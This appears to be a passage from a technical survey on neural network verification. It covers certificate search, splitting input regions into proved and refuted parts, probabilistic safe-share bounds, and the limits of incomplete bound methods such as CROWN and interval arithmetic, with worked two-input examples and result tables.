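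*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies searches that can use only label queries. The easiest case is a monotone function, whose output never falls when an input rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the output is 1. To test a possible certificate, the search sets all the other inputs to 0, which is the worst case. If the output is still 1, the certificate is valid. One label query therefore replaces a call to a verifier, and deletion needs at most n label queries for n inputs.

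| Function and access | Queries that are enough | Queries that any such search needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, moving one input at a time | n | In the order of n |
| Monotone, any label queries | In the order of k^8 · log n | In the order of k · log n |
| Any function, any label queries | In the order of 2^k · k · log n | In the order of 2^k + k · log n |

The bound with k^8 is smaller than n only when n is very large. For k = 3, k^8 is 6,561, so deletion would need fewer queries for an image with 784 pixels.

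Without monotonicity, the number of label queries grows exponentially with k. For example, a function might return 1 only if k unknown inputs have one particular pattern of values. A random query matches that pattern with probability 1/2^k, which is about one in a billion for k = 30, so nearly every query returns 0 and gives almost no information about which inputs matter.

An NP oracle removes this obstacle. It answers any question in NP in a single step, including whether a set of free input features allows a counterexample, so it acts like an instant complete verifier. In *Certification with an NP oracle*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) assume that the search also has the function's full circuit. They give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that, with high probability, finds a certificate of size on the order of k^5. The algorithm uses the oracle to sample inputs with output 0 and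 output 1 equally often, fixes the input feature that most often changes the result, and repeats.

Deletion with the same oracle has no comparable guarantee. For monotone functions, every minimal certificate has at most k inputs. But for some other functions, k is on the order of log n while a minimal certificate can contain a constant fraction of all n inputs. Deletion can therefore stop at a set exponentially larger than k.

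The smallest certificate for a particular input is hard to find even with the NP oracle. Blanc and colleagues prove that approximating its size to within a factor of n^(1-δ), for any fixed δ above 0, is as hard as the hardest problems in NP^NP. NP^NP contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve quickly with an NP oracle. Most complexity theorists expect that ordinary algorithms can't solve all of them quickly, even with that oracle.

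## Dividing a region into certified and refuted parts

The searches described so far grow a region around one reference input, and counterexamples limit how far it can grow. A search can also start with a fixed region and divide all of it into proved, refuted and undecided pieces. This shows how much of the region is unsafe, and where. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that an ordinary verifier can't rank two networks that both have a counterexample. The violations may cover a tiny part of the region in one network and most of it in the other.

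### Adding up the pieces

A proof covers every input in a piece, so the volumes of the proved pieces add up to a lower bound on the safe volume. A counterexample is a single point and has no volume, so counting a whole piece as unsafe requires a proof that every input in it violates the property. The search can get this proof by running the verifier on the negated property, as Marzari and colleagues do, or by computing an upper bound on the margin and checking that it is zero or below.

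In the two-input example, 91.0% of the box with limit 0.6 is safe. A search could divide this box by using a complete verifier to check both the property and its negation on each piece, then cutting every undecided piece into four equal squares.

| Width of the smallest pieces | Safe throughout | Unsafe throughout | Undecided | Number of undecided pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
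| 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 4 |
| 0.15 | 84.4% | 0% | 15.6% | 10 |
| 0.075 | 86.7% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 18 |
| 0.0375 | 89.5% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 38 |

In the last row, the safe share is proven to lie between 89.5% and 93.2%. A search that counted every piece with a counterexample as entirely unsafe would report an unsafe share of 15.6% at a width of 0.15, instead of the true 9.0%.

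The undecided pieces lie along the decision boundary, which is a line in this example. Halving their width roughly doubles their number and halves their total area. With n inputs, the boundary has n - 1 dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of undecided pieces by about 2^(n-1). That factor is 16 for the five-input collision avoidance networks and more than 500,000 for a network with 20 inputs.

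### VERAPAK's loop

VERAPAK, the tool that Davis and colleagues study, keeps a queue of regions it has not yet classified.

```
queue = { the whole region }

while queue is not empty and time remains:
    take a region R out of queue
    if R contains a known counterexample:
        split R
        put the pieces without the counterexample into queue
        R = the piece that contains it
    ask the verifier about R
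    if the answer is "safe" or "unsafe":   record R
    otherwise:
        split R
        attack each piece and store any counterexamples
        put the pieces into queue
```

To split a region, VERAPAK usually picks the M widest features and cuts each of their intervals into d equal parts, which gives d^M pieces. A region of 10 by 8 with d = 4 becomes 16 pieces of 2.5 by 2.

Suppose VERAPAK starts on the box with limit 0.6, uses d = 4, and already knows the counterexample (0.55, 0.5). It cuts the box into 16 squares of width 0.3 and sends the square that contains the counterexample to the verifier. The other 15 go back into the queue. A complete verifier would prove 12 of them safe and find counterexamples in the other three. Isolating the known counterexample first prevents a query about a larger, mostly safe region from failing because of that one point.

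VERAPAK's formal model labels the isolated square unsafe because of this one counterexample, although only 39% of its area is unsafe. This matters less if the user only wants counterexamples. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the VERAPAK team entered a version that was meant for training networks and produced as many counterexamples as possible, spread evenly over the region.

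### Why splitting needs a limit

A piece that the decision boundary crosses contains both safe and unsafe inputs, however small it is. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for it, and even a complete one can't prove it entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Splitting it leaves at least one piece that still touches the boundary, so a search without a limit can go on forever.

Davis and colleagues use the way computers store numbers to derive a limit on how many times a region can be split in succession. Cutting an interval of width W into d equal parts, k times in succession, leaves parts of width W/d^k. Two different single-precision numbers are at least 2^-149 apart, so an interval of width 1 can be halved at most 149 times. With N features, a chain of splits can contain at most N times as many splits.

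They used this limit in a proof written in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about code. Each region in the queue carries a budget of remaining splits, and its pieces all receive a smaller budget. The proof lets the verifier and the attack give any answer at any time, so it holds even if every answer is "unknown". Besides termination, it establishes two facts about each split:

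- The pieces together make up the original region exactly, and their volumes add up to its volume.
- Two pieces can share a side but no volume.

A map of the certified and refuted parts needs pieces that cover the whole region without overlapping. The search could miss violations in any gaps, and it would count any overlapping volume twice.

The termination result does not guarantee a practical running time. With two features of width 1, a chain can contain 298 halvings, which allows about 10^90 pieces. A practical search therefore needs a timeout or a minimum piece size, and must report any pieces left in the queue as undecided.

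The proof is also about a model of the splitting code that uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds. Davis and colleagues tested each Python function on 100,000 generated regions and found no violation of the proved properties. The tests allowed relative differences of 0.01%, so they could miss very small gaps between pieces.

### Which feature to cut

The choice of feature can determine whether splitting works. The box with limit 0.4 is safe, but interval arithmetic allows both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 to reach 0.8. It therefore bounds the sum of the two ReLUs by 1.6, which is too loose to prove that the sum stays below 1, as safety requires.

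We can now cut the box along x2 into five strips of width 0.16. In the strip from a to a + 0.16, x1 + x2 is at most 0.4 + a + 0.16, and x1 - x2 is at most 0.4 - a. These two limits add up to 0.96 for every a, so the margin is at least 0.04 and five bound computations prove the whole box. Four strips of width 0.2 would not be enough, because the limits would add up to exactly 1 and the guaranteed margin would be zero.

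Cutting only x1 never succeeds. The last slice, however thin, ends at x1 = 0.4 and contains the full range of x2, so its bound stays at 1.6. The search can prove only the slices that end below x1 = 0.1, which make up at most 62.5% of the box. It would keep splitting the rest forever, even though that part contains no counterexample or decision boundary.

Interval arithmetic fails here because it lets x2 be 0.4 in one neuron and -0.4 in the other at the same time. Narrowing the range of x2 reduces this error, but narrowing x1's doesn't. Other bounds lose precision elsewhere. With the triangle relaxation, halving the range of x1 first leads to a proof in five bound computations, while halving only x2's takes seven.

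Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe two rules that α,β-CROWN uses to choose a feature. One cuts the widest interval. The other uses the linear lower bound on the margin and cuts the feature with the largest value of

|coefficient in the bound| · width of the interval.

For the triangle relaxation at limit 0.4, the linear bound is 0.2 - x1. This gives x1 a score of 0.8 and x2 a score of 0, so the rule picks the better feature for that relaxation. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it doesn't always improve the result.

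A rule that chooses cuts only by their immediate gain might keep cutting the same feature. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use interval arithmetic to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bound. In one version, they also cut the widest interval at every k-th level of the tree, which ensures that every feature is eventually cut. Their completeness proof covers this version and the rule that always cuts the widest interval.

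In the two-input example, only one feature needed cutting. If every feature had to be cut into five parts, five features would give 3,125 pieces and ten would give almost ten million. A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of pieces at once, and reusing conflicts from a parent region saves some work on each piece, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of features. Splitting on inputs therefore works best when a few numbers describe all the changes of interest.

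### Covering a range of brightness with VeeP

Brightness is a single number that changes every pixel of an image together, so all versions of the image up to a given brightness form a one-dimensional range, even if the image has 150,000 input values. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, which covers such a range with certified intervals placed end to end. VeeP also handles contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. An extra layer at the front of the network converts the chosen change into pixel values, so the verifier can account for how the pixels depend on each other.

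LEVIS also combines several certified regions but leaves gaps between its balls, while VeeP starts each interval where the previous one ended. The width is hard to choose because narrow intervals need many calls to the verifier, while wide ones take longer to check and may fail. Ordinary branch and bound starts with the whole range and halves it after every failure, so it wastes time on intervals that are much too wide.

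VeeP predicts a good width w from its recent calls. It fits two curves to their results:

certified width per second = a · w · exp(-b · w)

lower bound on the margin = c + d · exp(g · w)

The first curve rises at small widths because each call covers more, then falls because wide intervals take much longer to check. Its peak is at w = 1/b. VeeP uses this width if the second curve predicts a positive margin there. Otherwise, it uses the widest interval with a positive predicted margin. For example, if b is 100, the peak is at 0.01, but if the predicted margin reaches zero at 0.006, VeeP tries a width just below 0.006.

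In one run, the goal was to cover brightness changes up to 0.2 for a photograph. VeeP began with fixed widths of 0.0001 and 0.001, which gave it enough results to fit the curves, and then used them to choose a width of 0.0028. The verifier proved all three intervals. A wrong prediction wastes time but can't make the certified range unsafe, because VeeP adds an interval only after the verifier proves it.

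### Results without counterexamples

VeeP's verifier, GPUPoly, is incomplete and returns no counterexamples. When GPUPoly fails to verify an interval, VeeP tries a narrower one. If GPUPoly still fails at a width of 0.00001, VeeP stops and assumes that the interval contains an adversarial example. This minimum width guarantees that the search ends, but GPUPoly may have failed only because its bounds were loose, so the network may be robust beyond the certified range.

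Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used a separate grid search to find real adversarial examples. They took the nearest one as the target and measured how much of the distance to it each method certified. The table compares VeeP with branch and bound and with cutting the range into equal intervals. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs and ImageNet of larger ones. The networks have between 311,000 and 600,000 neurons.

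| Network and type of change | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, brightness | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, brightness | 100% in 88 min | 58% in 150 min | Not tested |
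| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, brightness | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min | 59% in 83 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNet, brightness | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min | Not tested |
| ImageNet, AlexNet, lightness | 93% in 162 min | 3% in 180 min | Not tested |

The results for ResNet18 and AlexNet are averages over 10 images, and the other results are averages over 50. Where VeeP reached 100%, an incomplete verifier was enough to certify almost everything up to a real adversarial example. For hue on AlexNetTiny, an average of 22% of the distance remained undecided.

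In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tests without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as equal intervals. It took 1.2 times as long as a theoretical method that always uses the best next width, so better predictions could save little more time.

Adding a second type of change adds a dimension to the region and makes the task much harder. On ResNetTiny, brightness alone took 8 minutes on one graphics processor, while brightness and contrast together took 73 minutes on eight, which is over 70 times as much processor time.

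### Exact safe shares and guaranteed bounds

Sometimes the user needs to know only what share of the region is safe. Marzari and colleagues compute this exactly by splitting the region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. To ensure that the splitting ends, they can restrict the inputs to a finite grid. In their small example, which has two inputs rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs (87.7%) violate the property.

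They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Their faster method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the region at the median of sampled violations and keeps one side at random until exact counting becomes feasible. It then scales the count back up and reports a lower bound on the unsafe share that holds with high probability.

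Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that an input is safe, instead of counting exactly. Their algorithm, PV, adds up the probabilities of the boxes proved safe to get a lower bound, and subtracts the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe from 1 to get an upper bound. If all inputs are equally likely, these probabilities are shares of the volume. PV splits the most probable undecided boxes first and can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to answer the user's question. In the table for limit 0.6, a user who needs to know that at least 80% of the box is safe could stop at a width of 0.15.

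PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities, such as whether a hiring model accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others. On a set of robustness problems for the collision avoidance networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the earlier tool SpaceScanner.

Placing the cuts near the decision boundary can reduce the number of pieces. At limit 0.6, for example, a single cut at x1 = 0.39 gives one safe piece with 82.5% of the area, while the repeated halving in the table needed six pieces to prove 75%. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs, keep mainly those with outputs close to the boundary, and fit a regression tree to them. The leaves of the tree are boxes, which the verifier CROWN then tries to prove safe or unsafe. They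 report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound.

These methods work best on networks with few inputs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which extends a related approach to convolutional networks. PREMAP2 can estimate, for instance, how often a sticker covering part of an image changes the prediction.

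### Statistical guarantees

Sampling is faster than running a verifier but gives a weaker guarantee. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which uses the same splitting loop but tests random inputs instead of calling a verifier. It labels a box safe if 3,500 samples from the box all satisfy the property, and unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise, it splits the box.

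If n random samples contain no violation, the confidence that at least a fraction R of the box is safe is 1 - R^n. With 3,500 samples per box and up to 10,000 boxes, ε-ProVe gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each safe box violates the property. A box labelled safe can therefore still contain counterexamples. In the two-input example, only 0.01% of the box with x1 from -0.4999 to 0.5001 and x2 from -0.3 to 0.3 is unsafe, so 3,500 samples miss the violations about 70% of the time, although a gradient attack could easily find a counterexample.

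On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe computed a safe share of 78.5% in 0.4 seconds, while the exact method took 234 minutes to compute 79.1%. On one collision avoidance network, ε-ProVe labelled 97.5% of the region safe, while a million random samples gave an estimate of 99.3%. The 2.5% not labelled safe is more than three times the estimated unsafe share of 0.7%.

A theorem also guarantees that ε-ProVe finds at least a fraction ((k - 2)/k)^n of the safe volume, where n is the number of inputs, if the safe set consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest piece. For k = 10, this fraction is 64% with two inputs but below 1% with the 22 inputs of the robot navigation networks used in the experiments. The theorem also requires the smallest pieces to exceed 0.5% of the region when R is 99.5%. The experiments allowed up to 18 halvings, which can leave pieces as small as 0.0004% of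 the region, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) also gives high-confidence guarantees on how pure the regions are and how much they cover. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate enumeration while training a network that certifies a controller's safety, which reduces the number of training rounds.

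If the user does not need to know which parts of the region are unsafe, sampling can directly test what share of it is. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which checks whether this share is below a chosen threshold, with a chosen error and confidence. It only runs the network, without needing its weights. A simple estimate with an error of 0.001 and 99% confidence takes about 55 million samples, or more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image classifier. PROVERO uses a series of statistical tests to reduce the number of samples. This number does not depend on the number of input features, so sampling avoids the growth that limits splitting.

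| Method | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | Safe share on a finite grid | Certain, with a sound and complete verifier |
| PV | Lower and upper bound on the safe probability | Certain, with a sound verifier |
| ε-ProVe | Boxes labelled safe or unsafe | With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each safe box is unsafe |
| PROVERO | Whether the unsafe share is below a threshold | Correct within the chosen error and confidence |

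A classifier can have a small unsafe share and still have a small robustness radius. Baluta and colleagues describe two classifiers. The first has its nearest adversarial example further from the reference input, but has far more adversarial examples overall. The second is easier to attack with a small change to the input, but is the better choice for randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common prediction.

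## Certifying regions with incomplete bounds alone

VeeP certified nearly the whole distance to a real adversarial example on several networks, using a verifier that never returns a counterexample. Many other region searches also use incomplete bounds. The regions they certify are as safe as those from a complete verifier, but they are usually smaller, and the search provides no information about the inputs outside them.

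### One pass per region

An incomplete verifier of this kind computes a lower bound on the margin in one pass through the network. It does no branching, so its running time depends on the network's size and hardly at all on how hard the region is to verify. A graphics processor can bound many regions at once because the steps are the same for each.

CROWN, a widely used method, bounds the ReLU of an unstable neuron between two straight lines, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes. The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, CROWN replaces each neuron with one of its two lines until it has a linear function of the input features that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to compute.

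Interval arithmetic takes less computation than linear bounds. For a network with N layers of up to n neurons, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, give N·n² operations for interval arithmetic and N²·n³ for linear bounds. Linear bounds are usually tighter, but not always. If a ReLU neuron's input ranges from -1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 on its output, while a lower line through the origin with slope 0.5 gives -0.5. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher therefore compute both bounds at every layer and keep the tighter one.

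These bounds also have a gradient with respect to the limits of the box, so a search can calculate how moving each limit changes the guaranteed margin. MaRVeL could only estimate this effect.

### Optimising a box by gradient

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher choose 784 half-widths for a box around a digit image, one per pixel, so bisection is not enough. Their boxes are symmetric around the reference input, unlike MaRVeL's. They maximise the box's volume by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, while keeping the lower bound on the margin above a small positive constant.

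The search uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the objective for breaking this constraint and adjusts the penalty between rounds of gradient descent. The result may still break the constraint slightly, so the search ends by multiplying all half-widths by 0.99 until the bound proves the box robust.

In the two-input example, let a be the half-width of x1 and b the half-width of x2. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 1 - 2a - b, which is zero at a = b = 1/3. From there, widening either feature by the same small amount increases the logarithm of the area equally, but widening x1 lowers the bound twice as fast. The search therefore narrows x1 and widens x2 until b is twice a, which gives half-widths of 1/4 and 1/2. The area approaches 0.5, compared with 0.44 for the largest ball this relaxation can certify.

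The largest symmetric box that is actually safe is a square with both half-widths just below 1/2 and an area of almost 1. The relaxation therefore affects the shape of the certified box as well as its size. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher interpret such shapes as information about the decision boundary, but the certified box here is twice as high as it is wide only because the relaxation overestimates the effect of x1.

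The table gives their results for fully connected networks with three hidden layers. The half-widths are geometric averages over all features, and pixel values range from -1 to 1.

| Images | Training | Ball | Box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.031 | 0.035 | 1.1 |
| | Adversarial | 0.051 | 0.140 | 2.8 |
| Clothing | Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.014 | 1.1 |
| | Adversarial | 0.021 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
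| House numbers | Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 3.3 |
| | Adversarial | 0.005 | 0.028 | 5.2 |

Even the first row's small ratio, 1.13 before rounding, multiplies the volume of a box with 784 features by about 10^42. The gains are larger after adversarial training, when some pixels have half-widths of up to 0.4. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher suggest that these networks ignore many irrelevant pixels, so the box can be wide in those pixels without becoming much narrower in the others.

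The boxes for different images also had very similar shapes. On digits, the average cosine similarity between two images' lists of half-widths was 0.977 for the ordinary network and 0.996 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.75 for random lists. A search could therefore start from the shape found for another image.

All these experiments took several hours on one graphics processor. MaRVeL later found boxes several times as wide as those found with incomplete bounds alone, but its search took much longer.

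### The verifier's limit and the network's limit

An incomplete verifier can certify a ball only up to a radius that depends on its relaxation. We can compute this radius exactly for the two-input example.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius r | Certifies radii below | Largest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 - 4r | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 - 3r | 1/3 | 0.44 |
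| Complete verifier | 1 - 2r | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose bisection starts with the interval from 0 to 0.9 and uses the triangle relaxation. The verifier answers "unknown" at 0.45, "proved" at 0.225, "unknown" at 0.3375 and "proved" at 0.281. If the search lowers the upper end after every "unknown", it converges to 1/3 and never reaches the robustness radius of 0.5, however many queries it makes. The upper end is now only a radius at which the verifier failed to prove robustness, so the search can't report it as unsafe.

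A factor of 1.5 in the radius makes a modest difference with two features, but with 784 features it would change the volume by a factor of about 10^138.

We also can't tell from the size of a failed bound whether the region is unsafe. We can compare the safe box with limit 0.4 to a flatter box where x1 varies by up to 0.55 and x2 by up to 0.1.

| Box | Interval bound | Triangle bound | Real lowest margin |
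|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 up to 0.4 | -0.6 | -0.2 | 0.2 |
| x1 up to 0.55, x2 up to 0.1 | -0.3 | -0.2 | -0.1 |

The triangle relaxation gives the same bound for both boxes, although only one is safe, so a search couldn't use it to decide which box is more likely to be safe. Interval arithmetic gives the unsafe box the higher bound, so a search that relied on it would choose the wrong box.

### When a smaller region gets a worse bound

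Bisection assumes that if the verifier can prove a region, it can also prove every smaller region inside it. Baader, Mirman and Vechev show in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that interval arithmetic has this property. Shrinking the input box never widens the interval at any later step.

Linear bounds may not have this property. CROWN's result depends on the slope α of the line that bounds each neuron from below, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that standard CROWN sets this slope by a heuristic. A common rule sets the slope to 1 if the neuron's upper limit is further from zero than its lower limit, and to 0 otherwise.

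Suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x), which is at least 0.5 everywhere. If x ranges from -1.1 to 1, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the bound is 0.5. If the search then raises the lower limit to -0.9, the slope becomes 1 and the bound falls to -0.4. The verifier now returns "unknown" for part of a region it has already certified.

A variant called α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. In this example, it can move the slope back to 0 and recover the bound of 0.5. With the best possible slopes, the bound could not get worse on a smaller region, because the triangle for a narrower interval lies inside the triangle for a wider one. But gradient ascent runs for a limited number of steps and may stop before it finds those slopes, so the bound can still get worse. Ren and colleagues saw this happen along some branches of α,β-CROWN's search trees.

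Every proof remains valid, so a search should keep the largest region it has proved and not query parts of it again. However, the answer may switch between "proved" and "unknown" at several radii, and bisection may settle on one that isn't the largest.

### Adding an attack

Incomplete bounds give only a lower limit on the robustness radius, but an attack can supply an upper limit without a complete verifier. In the two-input example, the triangle relaxation proves that the radius is at least 1/3, and an attack that reaches (0.5, 0) shows that it is at most 0.5. If the attack finds nothing, the user has only the lower limit.

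In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between certified radii and the distances to adversarial examples. They found the radii by bisection with three versions of a convex relaxation, and the adversarial examples by projected gradient descent. The distances were 1.5 to 5 times the radii on digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times the radii on colour photographs. They compared only ten images per dataset because the tightest relaxation takes so much computation.

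They also fixed the radius and counted how many test digits each method could prove robust. The network in the table has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The greedy method computes linear bounds in one pass, while the best relaxation solves a linear program for every neuron. The mixed-integer verifier could run for up to an hour per query.

| Training and radius | Greedy bounds prove | Best relaxation proves | Mixed-integer verifier proves | Attack finds nothing |
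|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24% | 34% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 29% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| Trained on bounds, 0.1 | 82% | 83% | 86% | 87% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation and the attack together leave 46% of the digits undecided. The mixed-integer verifier leaves 18% undecided, and it found counterexamples for fewer than 1% of digits beyond those the attack had already refuted. Loose bounds therefore account for much of the gap between the two limits. The experiments of Carlini and colleagues, where the attack came close to the optimum on average, also support this conclusion.

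### Why a tighter relaxation helps only so far

The best relaxation in this table is the tightest possible if the verifier relaxes each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues prove that a large family of earlier methods, including those that work on the dual problem (an equivalent way of computing the bound), can't do better. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In their experiments, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines, the tightest relaxation closed only a small part of the gap.

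In the two-input example, the triangle relaxation lets both neurons exceed their real outputs at the same time. A relaxation that treats the neurons jointly allows only averages of output pairs that the network can produce. The two outputs then sum to at most 2r, so the verifier can certify every radius below 1/2.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxations are also incomplete on general networks, however much computation they use. A verifier can regain completeness by rewriting the network in an equivalent form or by splitting the region into convex pieces.

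### What intervals can and cannot prove

The looseness of a bound depends on the network's weights as well as the relaxation, so a different network might be easier to prove robust. Two theorems about interval arithmetic seem to conflict on whether this is true.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at -2, 0 and 2, with labels -1, 1 and -1. The network should give the right sign at every input less than 1 away from each point. They prove that interval arithmetic cannot certify all three regions for any ReLU network, regardless of its size.

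Regions with different labels meet at -1 and 1. The network's output is continuous and changes sign at these points, so it must be exactly 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two inputs, the bounds from interval arithmetic also contain that output for some interval strictly between them. The verifier therefore cannot rule out an output of 0 on some interval inside the middle region, even though the real output is positive throughout.

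A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and the network outputs exactly 1 or -1 at each point. For any α up to 1, interval arithmetic can't prove that the network is robust within a radius of α around every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. That is nine points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. A robust network with one hidden layer exists for any number of these points, so the limit comes from the verifier.

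Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function and any error δ above 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and is easy to bound with interval arithmetic. On every box, the limits computed for the network are within δ of the function's real minimum and maximum. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar result for other activation functions. It follows that if an ideal robust classifier exists, there is also a network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic.

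Both theorems can hold because an error of δ matters only where the margin is small. Suppose the target function for the three points is 1 - |x| in the middle region, and δ is 0.1. On the interval from -0.8 to 0.8, the function is at least 0.2, so the interval bound is at least 0.1 and certifies the region. On the interval from -0.95 to 0.95, the function's minimum is 0.05, so the bound may be negative. A smaller δ would work for this interval but could fail on a wider one with endpoints closer to -1 and 1. For every radius below 1 there is a suitable network, but no single network works for all of them.

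The general impossibility result thus doesn't rule out networks that are provable at 99% of the largest possible radius. This result alone can't explain failures at radii well below the limit, though Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as explaining the low certified accuracy of real networks.

The existence theorem also has limited practical use because it provides no training method. Interval bounds can differ between two expressions of the same function. For example, 1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) and ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)) are equal for every x. On inputs from 0 to 2, interval arithmetic gives a range of -1 to 2 for the longer expression and the correct range, 0 to 1, for the shorter one. But Mirman and colleagues note that translating an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

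Tighter relaxations avoid the three-point limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) reports that every continuous piecewise linear function of one input has a single-layer representation for which joint relaxations give exact bounds.

### Exact and approximate radii for checking inputs

Some uses of the robustness radius don't need its exact value. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, compute a radius for each input as it arrives and reject the input if the radius is too small. They found that misclassified inputs, including adversarial examples, tend to lie closer to a decision boundary than correctly classified ones.

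One experiment ran the same bisection with a complete and an incomplete version of the verifier ERAN. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, each complete query took 11 seconds on average and each incomplete query took less than a second. At about eight queries per input, the search took about a minute and a half with the complete verifier and a few seconds with the incomplete one. The radii found with the incomplete verifier were between 44% and 100% of the exact radii, excluding inputs for which it certified nothing.

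On a convolutional digit classifier, the complete version had not found the exact radii after several days. The approximate radii still separated most correctly classified digits from most misclassified and adversarial ones. With a threshold of 0.01, the check rejected 3% of the correctly classified digits, 75% of the misclassified ones and between 95% and 100% of the adversarial examples, depending on the attack.

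The check works because it depends only on the order of the radii, and a verifier that underestimates all of them by similar factors preserves most of that order. It worked less well on a colour photograph classifier that was 74% accurate, where one type of adversarial example had almost the same radii as correctly classified images. Larger changes to an image also produced adversarial examples with larger radii, so an attacker who knows the threshold might evade the check.

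### FAME: freeing many features with one bound

Incomplete bounds can be especially useful in searching for a robust explanation, which otherwise takes about one query per feature. *FAME*, published in March 2026, uses CROWN's linear bounds to free many features at once.

Features that are each proved safe to free alone may not be safe to free together, because their effects can combine. A linear bound over the whole region accounts for this, since the most that a set of features can lower the bound is the sum of the most that each can lower it alone. FAME can free any set of features for which this sum is less than the bound at the reference input.

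With two classes, choosing the features with the lowest costs gives the largest set. With more classes, a feature has a different cost for each rival class, and finding the largest set is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule, which was 9 to 13 times as fast as solving this problem exactly and gave explanations with only six to nine more features on average.

If the region is too large, however, the bound may already be negative at the reference input. In the two-input example with a limit of 0.8, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of -0.6 - x1, so FAME could not free any feature. It therefore starts with a region in which at most m features may vary at once. With m = 1, both sums range only from -0.8 to 0.8, and the bound becomes 0.2 - x1. Freeing x1 would lower this bound by 0.8, while freeing x2 would not change it, so FAME frees x2. The result, {x1}, is the same minimal explanation that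 a complete verifier would give. On larger networks, FAME recomputes the bounds after freeing a set of features and tries to free more.

The experiments compared FAME with VeriX+, which used the complete verifier Marabou. The table gives the average number of fixed features and the average time. The last column shows the results of running VeriX+ on FAME's explanation to try to reduce it further.

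| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
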